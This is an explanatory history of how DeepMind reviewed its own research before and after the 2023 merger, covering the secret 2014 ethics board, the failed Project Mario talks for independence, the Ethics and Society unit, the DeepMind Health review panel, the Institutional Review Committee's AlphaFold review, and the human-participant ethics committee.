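# How DeepMind reviewed its own research before 2023, and what the Responsibility and Safety Council inherited

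## What was the ethics board that Google promised in 2014, and what became of it?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, in London in 2010. Its goal from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Google bought the company in January 2014, at a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind then ran as a separate unit for nine years, first inside Google and from 2015 under Alphabet, the parent company that Google created that year. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google did this to keep from falling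 behind its competitors.

The founders expected AGI to be powerful enough to do enormous damage in the wrong hands. Legg had told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the gravest risk of the century. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they also believed that no single corporation should control such a technology. That belief conflicted with selling the company to one of the largest corporations in the world. The ethics board was their attempt to use Google's money and computers while keeping some check on what Google did with the results.

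Other bodies followed the ethics board. From 2016, an Independent Review Panel of outside experts examined DeepMind's health business and published annual reports. DeepMind Ethics and Society, a unit that researched the social effects of AI, opened in October 2017. Inside the company, the Institutional Review Committee (IRC) evaluated projects, papers and collaborations, while a separate Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee handled studies with human participants. Since the merger, Google DeepMind's internal review group has been the Responsibility and Safety Council. Of these bodies, the ethics board is the most secretive and the only one that journalists have described as having control over AGI.

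### The promise

The Information, a technology news site, reported at the time of the sale that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. DeepMind's founders reportedly also secured a ban on using their technology for weapons or surveillance. Google and DeepMind have never published the terms, so nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

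Outsiders had trouble guessing what the board was for. In February 2014, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had US military contracts. They also acknowledged that Google might simply want a better search engine. As far as they could tell, the board could have been either a routine precaution or a desperate attempt to prevent human extinction.

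In 2019 *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of The Economist, gave a much more specific account, describing a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's summary, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the two companies signed the agreement in the year before the acquisition. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The magazine's source, a person familiar with the transaction, insisted that the concession was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. 9to5Google reported only a rumour about the board's membership, which was that all three founders sat on it.

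If this description is right, Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and agreed not to control AGI, the one thing the company existed to make. But the description comes from a single unnamed person, and nobody has published the contract. It also leaves open who decides whether a system counts as AGI. Until somebody makes that decision, the board has nothing to control. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, was not AGI, and neither was anything else DeepMind had built by 2019. On this reading, Google could own and use all of it in the ordinary way, and the board could have full legal force but no work to do for decades.

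The board reportedly included DeepMind's founders, who after the sale were employees of the company they were supposed to restrain. They could perhaps refuse to hand over an AGI, but until then Google paid their salaries and their laboratory's bills.

### The board at work

Suleyman answered questions about the board more often than DeepMind's other founders, and his answers changed over time. At a Bloomberg conference in 2015, he declined to name the members and said only, "We will make it public in due course", according to Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*. In the same talk, he called existential risk (the danger that AI might destroy humanity) a distraction from the core ethics and safety issues, although DeepMind had made an AGI ethics board a condition of its sale.

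At the end of 2016, Google was still keeping the board members' names secret. Nature World News (2016), a second-hand and rather garbled account of Suleyman's remarks, quotes him as calling the board just "one component of the whole apparatus". It also reports him saying that the board would focus on fully general learning systems and that the risks it would consider were still decades away. Google was also building a wider team of academics, policy researchers, economists and lawyers, which then had three or four people. When someone asked what gave Google the right to choose the board's members without any oversight, Suleyman said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, the same question, but he does not seem to have shared Page's answer.

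The Guardian asked repeatedly who sat on the board and what it did, and got no reply. In October 2017, when DeepMind launched its Ethics and Society unit, Suleyman told Wired UK that the company's internal ethics board dealt with the ethical questions of AGI, which he said was 10 to 30 years away. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported this remark alongside the criticism DeepMind was facing over its access to National Health Service patient records. By Suleyman's description, the board was not reviewing the work DeepMind was doing at the time, including its work with patient records.

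The only meeting that anyone has described took place at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop the sale. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, which Time excerpted, Musk and his friend Luke Nosek spent an hour on Skype telling Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. They also tried to raise money for a rival bid. After they failed, Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others attended its first meeting. Isaacson writes that there was never a second one, and that Musk decided the council was a sham.

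Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book on Hassabis and DeepMind published in March 2026, also places the first safety board meeting at SpaceX, in August 2015. Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as the Council on Foreign Relations explained in *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Isaacson's main subject was Musk. Hassabis and Musk had no reason to polish each other's stories, so the books' agreement is some evidence that the meeting took place at SpaceX and came to nothing.

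Part of the reason is that two of the outsiders in the room at SpaceX went on to support a rival laboratory, and Google could hardly keep briefing them about DeepMind's progress. Time's excerpt describes dinners where Musk and his guests discussed how to counter Google and promote AI safety. In December 2015, four months after the date Mallaby gives, Musk helped to found OpenAI as a competitor, and Hoffman was among its first backers.

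The accounts are hard to reconcile. The Guardian understood that the board had convened by January 2016, while Isaacson describes a council that met once and then ended. Yet in October 2017 Suleyman spoke of an internal ethics board in the present tense, and in 2019 the magazine *1843* still described one with legal control of AGI. The SpaceX group may have lapsed after Musk left, with a smaller board of insiders continuing under the agreement, or there may only ever have been one board, which existed on paper and had met once. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because *1843* mentions the founders as members and Isaacson's story is about outsiders, but Google has never confirmed either. No decision by any such board has become public.

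### Project Mario

From 2015 on, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for independence and a new oversight board, so they evidently did not think the 2014 arrangement was enough. The talks were code-named Project Mario, and Mallaby's book is the main source on them.

The proposed board would have had nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet owned DeepMind outright but would have had no more votes than its subsidiary. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed at least two of the independents to outvote the other. Much would therefore have depended on who picked the independents, which is what Suleyman's questioner wanted to know in 2016.

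In 2016 the two sides drew up a term sheet, an outline of the main terms for a later contract. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected. The founders then made plans to leave Google with money from outside investors. This was probably their best threat, since Google owned the company and its intellectual property but could not stop the researchers from resigning. But leaving would have meant losing Google's computers and cash, which were part of the reason they had sold the company. The two sides drew up a second term sheet in 2018, and that deal also collapsed.

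Suleyman describes the same ambition in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book on the control of powerful technologies. The founders hoped to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with an independent board of trustees in addition to the directors who ran the business. The trustees would have done more of their work in public, and the company's ethical commitments would have been legally binding. As one of the people who proposed the idea, Suleyman describes it more favourably than Google ever has.

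DeepMind's talks with Google ended in the spring of 2021. Parmy Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal that May, and Singh summarised her story. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Google had paid more than $500 million for a unit that still lost money, and saw no financial sense in the proposals. In late April, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

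The Verge, in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind had asked for a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats, but Google executives held most of the seats on the one it got. Tech Brew (2021) noted that Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, gained a seat on the council after Google made him a vice-president for AI policy in December 2019, following leave from DeepMind over complaints that he bullied staff. But by then he was a Google executive himself, with two layers of management between him and Pichai.

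The founders spent some six years bargaining for a new board, which is hard to explain if the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement already gave them sole control of AGI, as *1843* reported in 2019. The agreement may have covered only AGI, while Project Mario would have given DeepMind a say over everything it built on the way there. Or *1843*'s source may have overstated what the agreement did. Neither company has said whether the agreement survived the end of the talks, or whether it is in force today.

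### What the founders concluded

After this, Hassabis had a low opinion of governance structures. He later concluded that they do not secure safety and that it matters more to take part in the decisions.

His experience gives him some reason to think so. No second meeting followed the one at SpaceX. In 2019 Google announced an outside panel called the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, counts among the failures of such bodies. Employees objected to some of its members, and Google dissolved it in under two weeks. Legal power has not guaranteed success either. OpenAI's non-profit board had full authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

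Still, most of this evidence concerns weak boards. Google's external council could only have advised, and no one has described any powers that the SpaceX group had. Google never agreed to a board with Project Mario's nine seats and binding votes, so these failures are weak evidence of how one would have done. OpenAI is stronger evidence for Hassabis's view, but staff and investors defeated the board there, which suggests that a board with legal authority also needs their support, more than that legal authority is useless. Schuett points to Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding on the company. So a large technology firm can accept outside control, although a ruling on a post affects Meta far less than a ruling on AGI might have affected Google.

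Influence that depends on a person's role can weaken when the role changes. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted his memo to staff, in which he presented the move as his own choice and said it would give him time to "focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, took over day-to-day control. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), a DeepMind engineer said that some colleagues wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that others feared the old firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and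 said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. It is too early to tell who is right, but Hassabis's influence now depends on how far Pichai and Kavukcuoglu choose to listen to him, whereas a binding board seat would not have depended on their willingness to listen.

Hassabis still supports outside control. In 2026 he called for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government to oversee the companies that build the most advanced models, according to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He seems to have lost faith only in boards that a company sets up for itself and can argue out of existence. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, made a related argument in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He said safety advocates should build up expert oversight instead of seeking commitments from companies.

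Suleyman has continued to argue that more people should be involved in decisions about AI. In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he discussed his failed efforts to involve them.

The bar on weapons and surveillance was the most concrete condition the founders reportedly obtained in 2014, and it has fared no better than the board. Google dropped its own company-wide pledge against such uses in 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned after trying to prevent the deal. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary that relays Turner's story, treats this as a plain breach of what Hassabis was promised when he sold DeepMind. It may be, but the bar may also have covered only the technology DeepMind had at the time, or ended with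 the merger. Nobody outside Google can tell without the text of the 2014 agreement.

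## What did DeepMind Ethics and Society do, and did it review DeepMind's own research?

Going by DeepMind's own descriptions, DeepMind Ethics and Society (DMES) did not review the company's research. When DeepMind announced the unit on 3 October 2017, it described a team that would do and fund research, and mentioned no power to approve, change or stop a project. A separate group of outsiders, the Independent Review Panel, examined DeepMind's work with British hospitals, and closed after Google took that work over.

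### A research unit with outside advisers

The unit's two leaders, Sean Legassick and Verity Harding, announced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017). Harding had run public policy for Google's European business and Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). They gave the unit two aims: to help the people who build AI apply ethics in their work, and to help society foresee and steer AI's effects. Their premise was that AI should stay under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes, and they argued that working out what this means in practice takes rigorous research.

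IBTimes UK reported that the unit had been in development for more than 18 months, so DeepMind must have started planning it by the spring of 2016. The press first took up the hospital records story around that time, and the regulator's ruling came more than a year later, three months before the unit launched. SiliconANGLE's headline, however, presents the unit as a response to the scandal over the records.

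DMES was small. Quartz reported that it began with eight full-time researchers and nine partner institutions, and that DeepMind planned to have 25 people there within a year. For comparison, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the 2019 *1843* article that revealed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement.

Six outside fellows advised the unit. DeepMind named five of them in its review of the year, *2017* (2017): the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of superintelligent AI; the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres; James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute; and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. At the launch, DeepMind called the fellows independent advisers who would "help provide oversight", as quoted in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public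 confidence*. This probably meant oversight of the unit, since DeepMind's review of the year describes the fellows as guiding the unit's research. Guiding the work of its eight researchers would not by itself have given the fellows authority to stop another team from training a model.

Harding and Legassick also published five principles, which they had drawn up with the fellows, other academics and civil society groups. The unit's work was to benefit society, rest on rigorous evidence, be transparent and open, draw on many disciplines, and include the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, the unit promised to have its papers peer reviewed, to be open about its research funding, and not to use its grants to influence other researchers. Outsiders could check at least the first two commitments.

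Most of the principles are rules for doing ethics research. Only the first concerns what the rest of DeepMind was building. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* paraphrases it as developing AI that serves "the global social and environmental good". That aim was too broad to determine whether a particular project should go ahead, and DeepMind did not ask the unit to make such decisions.

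The list of key ethical challenges was equally broad, covering privacy and fairness, the economic effects of automation, governance and accountability, the unintended consequences of using AI, AI's morals and values, and other complex problems. Governance and accountability could easily have included DeepMind's own. The Verge (2017) suggested this, noting that the company's internal ethics board was still a mystery and that DMES could presumably study how open a private AI company should be.

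### Advice without a veto

The Verge reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the staff who built DeepMind's products and would not help make them. Quartz saw no indication that the unit would look at DeepMind's own work.

SiliconANGLE was more hopeful. It expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work, and thought an in-house ethics team could help keep the company from misusing its technology. That fits the unit's aim of helping technologists put ethics into practice. But guidelines constrain a project only if someone has to follow them, and Legassick and Harding did not say in their announcement that anyone would have to.

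The unit may later have worked more closely with DeepMind's researchers. On an undated web page, *We want AI to benefit the world*, DeepMind wrote that its ethicists and policy researchers "work closely with our AI research team" to understand the effects of technical advances and find ways to reduce risk. A researcher with doubts about a project could presumably have asked them for advice, and some projects may have changed as a result, but project leaders could ignore that advice. The Institutional Review Committee was responsible for formally vetting projects and papers.

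Critics at the time were more interested in the ethics board. Quartz's headline was that DeepMind now had two ethics groups, one of them still secret. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* noted that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch had said the company should name the secret group's members. The criticism was fair, because DeepMind had named the advisers who had no say over its technology but not the board members who reportedly had a great deal. Suleyman told Wired that he wanted AI systems in production to be "our highest collective selves" and to respect human rights and civil rights law, but The Verge reported that the new unit would have no part in building those systems.

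### Events, grants and citizens' juries

Much of the unit's work that DeepMind has described took place outside the company. In late 2017, DeepMind held a session on algorithmic bias and limits on lethal autonomous weapons at the Wired Live conference. Speakers included Joy Buolamwini, who leads the Algorithmic Justice League, and experts from Human Rights Watch, the campaign group Article 36 and the British armed forces. The unit planned to publish its first research papers in 2018.

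DeepMind also supported the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the RSA, a social policy charity, in running public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence on a question and then gives its view. DeepMind gave several universities unrestricted grants, which they could spend as they chose. This was consistent with the promise not to influence other researchers, although a university hoping for a second grant may still be less critical of DeepMind.

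DeepMind says on the same page that it helped found the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies, academics and charities. DeepMind co-chaired the partnership in 2017 and reported 43 new members that year. Quartz wrote in October 2017 that the partnership had done little since May except retweet its board members.

### The Royal Free records

The Independent Review Panel examined a narrower subject much more closely. DeepMind Health, the company's medical division, had built an app called Streams, which alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden and often symptomless failure of the kidneys. Streams displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula on a phone or tablet, and did not use AI.

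In October and November 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that it could test the app. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that the arrangement had broken data protection law, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*. The hospital trust was legally at fault for handing over the records. Suleyman still apologised, according to Fortune (2019), and DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the NHS and its rules on patient data were.

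DeepMind had announced the panel along with the health division in February 2016, a few months after the records were transferred. According to the Science Media Centre, the panel's members were invited that June. Suleyman chose the nine members, but said in the panel's first report that he had known none of them beforehand. The members elected a chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who ran a research forum at Jesus College, Cambridge.

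The reviewers had unusual freedom for a panel set up by the company it reviewed. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported that its members signed no secrecy agreement, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and set their own agenda. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year to hire any experts without asking permission. The panel's only obligation was to publish an annual report. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to adopt similar arrangements.

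The panel spent the money on specialists who could check DeepMind's work independently. A security firm tested DeepMind's systems for two weeks and found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Ergonomics specialists found that clinicians could not use the Streams screen while wearing surgical gloves. A technology lawyer, Peter Wainman, examined the unredacted contracts and concluded that DeepMind had only been a data processor, handling the records on the hospital's instructions. The hospital remained the data controller, with the main legal responsibility for how the records were used. Wainman found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence.

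The panel's report came out two days after the regulator's ruling, but its members had written it without knowing the result. Both the panel and the regulator held the hospital responsible. The panel had no role in reviewing the Royal Free, so it declined to comment further on the transfer at issue. It criticised the original agreement as unclear, and told DeepMind to publish all future contracts with public bodies and urgently address the public's fear that Google would get hold of patient data.

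DeepMind Health accepted most of this in *Independent Reviewers*, its point-by-point reply. It promised to publish all its NHS contracts with minimal redactions and conceded that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed. It also agreed to write terms of reference for the panel and to pay the previously unpaid members £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director.

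### Bracken, Huppert and the end of the panel

One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Several people familiar with his departure told Hodson that Bracken worried the panel was more for show than for genuine oversight. By their account, he had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on an organisation's board and hold its managers to account, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind told Hodson it had "no recollection" of the incident. The company had evidently been willing to pay the reviewers as non-executive directors.

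Huppert defended the panel, arguing that it delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected because its members could speak openly. His argument has some merit. Directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, so the powers Bracken wanted might have taken away the panel's freedom to publish. The panel used that freedom to publish its lawyer's conclusions and its testers' results. But it could only make recommendations, so DeepMind Health acted on the 2017 report by choice.

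In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) came close to making Bracken's point. The panel, which now had eight members, set out twelve principles for judging the division, including privacy, transparency, reasonable profit and avoiding monopoly. It asked how DeepMind Health expected to make money, and whether Alphabet could one day order it to do something it had promised not to do. It also pointed out that a breast cancer project would store data on Google's cloud service, although DeepMind's website promised that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The panel saw no danger to patients in this, but wanted DeepMind to explain the promise in plain language. It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

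DeepMind (2018) replied that it was still developing its longer-term business model and would share its ideas later. On 13 November 2018, five months after the report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They called this a major milestone and said that using Google's scale had been one reason for DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites.

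Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data with Google's products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that other Google products could not use the data. These safeguards were narrower than Suleyman's promise, since Streams was itself about to become a Google product.

Google did not keep the panel after the move. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported. Google could have recruited reviewers from other countries, and it did discuss restructuring the panel in 2018, but in 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was disbanding the panel instead. According to Engadget's summary of the story, *Google reportedly disbands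 review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members had questioned how much information they could get, what force their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Huppert, the panel's chair, had described its access as "almost unfettered" in the panel's first report. Either the access got worse after 2017, or some members had never been as satisfied with it as he was.

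## How did the Institutional Review Committee judge projects, papers and partnerships?

The Institutional Review Committee (IRC) was an internal group of specialists that met every two weeks to advise DeepMind's research teams. Its standard was the company's own list of ethical commitments. DeepMind has described only one of the committee's reviews in detail, that of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. Most of the changes that outsiders can trace in that case came from experts DeepMind consulted, and the committee then endorsed the release plan. Studies with human participants went to a separate committee that included academics from outside the company.

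### The published procedure

The fullest account comes from DeepMind's own managers. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022), Kavukcuoglu, Kohli, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and two colleagues wrote that the IRC evaluated projects, papers and collaborations. So in principle, a team could go before the committee when it proposed work, when it took on a partner and again when it wanted to publish.

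The committee had a rotating membership of machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy professionals. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the committee regularly found ways to widen a technology's benefits, suggested changing or slowing down some research or applications, and identified projects that needed more outside advice. They did not list stopping a project among its actions.

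The committee judged work against DeepMind's Operating Principles. In these, DeepMind committed itself to social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, sharing knowledge responsibly, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It ruled out weapons, certain surveillance technologies, technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights, and technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm.

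Some of these are much easier to apply than others. Reviewers can usually recognise a weapon, but to judge "overall harm" they have to weigh a technology's dangers against its benefits. A dangerous system could therefore pass if they expected it to do more good than harm. DeepMind has not published any guidance on how the committee weighed the two.

### What DeepMind has not disclosed

Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dates the IRC to 2019 in *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), citing the company's human rights policy. Ibrahim (2022) writes in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that soon after she joined in 2018, she formalised a "multidisciplinary leadership group" to advise on the risks and social impact of DeepMind's research. She gave it no name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted people to talk candidly first.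 This was probably the IRC or its forerunner, since the dates and description fit, though she does not use that name.

DeepMind has never publicly named the committee's chair. Ibrahim is the most likely candidate, since the World Economic Forum's biography, *Lila Ibrahim*, lists her as chairing DeepMind's cross-functional responsibility initiatives. It also puts her in charge of governance and ethics, policy, and communications. If she did chair the IRC, one executive was responsible both for judging the company's research and for its public image.

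How cases reached the committee is also unknown. At a London conference in 2022, someone asked Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, what the company had learned from the Royal Free affair. He said DeepMind had to be able to review projects when they started and go through them step by step, with "the right eyes on the work", according to IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022*. That suggests early review, although Murdoch did not mention the IRC. DeepMind has not explained whether every project had to go to the committee, whether managers chose which ones did, or whether a worried researcher could refer a colleague's work. A committee that met every two weeks could hardly have examined everything that hundreds of researchers produced, so somebody must have selected or sorted the cases.

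DeepMind also has not said whether the committee's view was binding. Its managers wrote that the IRC "endorsed" releases and made suggestions, and Ibrahim wrote that her group "advises". Google's *ai principles review process* is more direct, stating that the reviewers who apply the company-wide AI Principles decide whether to pursue an application. The IRC may have had similar power in practice. If senior managers sat on it, as Ibrahim's description of a leadership group implies, few project leaders would have ignored its advice.

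The IRC is not publicly known to have refused any project. It may never have refused one, or it may have done so privately. The committee's existence may also have led teams to drop doubtful ideas before review, which outsiders could not have seen.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had worked on this problem for 50 years, because a protein's shape helps to explain what it does and finding the shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing AlphaFold for CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only just discovered. The company realised that AlphaFold might do very well and began to consider what would follow if it did.

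The committee asked itself, and then outsiders, how AlphaFold could speed up biological research, what the unintended consequences might be, and how DeepMind could share the system responsibly. Many of the issues lay outside its expertise, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not name the specialists and only summarized their advice.

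DeepMind was initially cautious about misuse. Some proteins are poisons, and a tool that helps drug designers might conceivably help someone trying to do harm. The discussions persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make causing harm meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers would remain. This conclusion applied only to AlphaFold, and DeepMind accepted that it would have to evaluate future advances carefully. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access. There is no record of whether any of them disagreed.

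AlphaFold gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure it predicts, and DeepMind had considered leaving out the low-confidence predictions. The experts convinced it to publish them with clear labels. According to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), which is based on an interview with Ibrahim, one reason this was useful to biologists is that low confidence is a good indication that a protein is disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape.

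The experts also warned that AlphaFold could widen the gap between rich and poor fields of science. They urged DeepMind to give practical help to people working on neglected tropical diseases, which attract little research money.

On the basis of this advice, the IRC endorsed a set of releases:

- two papers in *Nature*, with open source code;
- a free public database, run with the European Bioinformatics Institute, which at first covered every protein in the human body;
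- three-dimensional images in the database, with prominent labels for high and low confidence;
- partnerships with underfunded groups, including one that develops drugs for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis and another that works on plastic-eating enzymes.

The change of plan on low-confidence predictions therefore came from the experts, as did the reassurance about misuse and the push for neglected diseases. The committee's only recorded contribution is its endorsement of the package, though it may well have done more. One of its jobs was to recommend outside consultation, so it could have sent the AlphaFold team to the experts, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say only that "we" took that step.

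The timing is unclear too. Their list of endorsed releases runs from the 2021 papers to the 2022 expansion of the database to more than 200 million structures, nearly every protein known to science. They do not mention whether the committee met again to consider the expansion.

The release seems to have gone well. In September 2022 DeepMind knew of no misuse, and by February 2023 more than a million researchers had used the database, according to TNW. But AlphaFold was a fairly easy case for a review committee. Publishing it was good for biology and for DeepMind's reputation, and the experts were largely in favour. A much harder test would have been a system that DeepMind badly wanted to release but its advisers wanted to hold back, and DeepMind has not described such a case. It also chose to publicise this review after the release had succeeded.

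### Experiments with people

The Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) had a narrower job. Paterson and Hawkins wrote in *Best practices for data enrichment* (November 2022) that DeepMind had created it more than three years earlier, so by late 2019. The company modelled it on the institutional review boards of hospitals and universities, which protect the dignity, rights and welfare of research participants. It also has more outside involvement than the IRC appears to have had. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describe it as run within Google DeepMind but "staffed/chaired by academics from outside the company".

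HuBREC considered how a study would affect its participants, while the IRC was supposed to consider how a technology might affect everyone else. A project could raise both kinds of question. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a study, approved by HuBREC, in which groups of four people played an online investment game, often with one player starting out much richer than the others. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing the proceeds, then asked players to vote between its rule and others. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares and 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to how much of their starting money they had put in.

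HuBREC was concerned with whether the players had agreed to take part and whether the researchers treated them properly. If anyone at DeepMind reviewed whether a government should ever let an AI system decide how to distribute wealth, it would have been the IRC, because that question is about the technology's effects.

HuBREC's decisions are easier to trace than the IRC's because researchers often cite them by number. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which tested how people judge wildlife photographs with help from an AI system, cites approval 21 008. The researchers paid participants £7 for 20 to 30 minutes' work, warned them that some pictures might show predators with their prey, and told them that taking part was voluntary. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, whose human experiments ran in 2023, names only "the DeepMind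 independent ethical review committee", which was probably HuBREC.

HuBREC approved some studies that raised ethical difficulties. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* carries the number 19/002, which suggests that it was among HuBREC's first cases. The researchers told participants that they were in a group with three other people, but the other members were not human. McKee advises researchers to avoid deception if possible, and otherwise to tell participants the truth afterwards. For *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a small test of a new way to moderate a chatbot's replies, the researchers recruited 30 volunteers through Google DeepMind's internal message channels. HuBREC gave the plan a "favorable opinion". All 30 volunteers consented, but McKee warns that employees may feel pressure to say yes when colleagues invite them into a study.

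Even so, DeepMind was ahead of much of its field. McKee used a language model to check 9,556 papers presented at two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the 838 that had collected new data from people, only about 26% reported an independent ethical review. HuBREC has outlasted the 2023 merger. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, published in 2026, still followed its guidelines in recruiting 880 people at £12 an hour.

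### Paid data workers

AI companies also pay large numbers of people to label data and to judge what models produce. DeepMind did not usually count these workers as research participants, because it was not studying them. In 2022 it drew up rules for such work with the Partnership on AI. Research teams had to:

1. pay every worker above the local living wage;
2. run a small pilot before the full project;
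3. choose workers suited to the task;
4. give them instructions that someone had checked;
5. set up clear and regular ways to communicate with them.

The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* explains how DeepMind enforced this. Every team that wanted data from people filled in the same application form. Staff then sent studies of research participants to an ethics board, and data work to a group from DeepMind's ethics, legal, security and data teams. A team with a strong justification could ask for an exception, but never to the living wage or the requirement to give workers a way to contact the researchers. DeepMind also banned mass rejections without a reason. In a mass rejection, a client refuses a large batch of finished tasks, and the workers often lose both their pay and their ratings.

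These are firmer powers than any DeepMind has described for the IRC. Project leaders knew in advance which two rules the reviewers could not waive. The rules still had gaps. For example, some labour platforms reveal only a worker's country, so researchers could use a national average, which may be too low to live on in an expensive city.

Data workers also had less outside protection than research participants, because DeepMind's own staff reviewed their projects. The difference matters because, as the Partnership on AI acknowledged, the line between the two groups is blurred. A worker who gives an instinctive reaction to a chatbot's answer does much the same thing as a volunteer in a psychology experiment.

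### Complaints about too much review and too little

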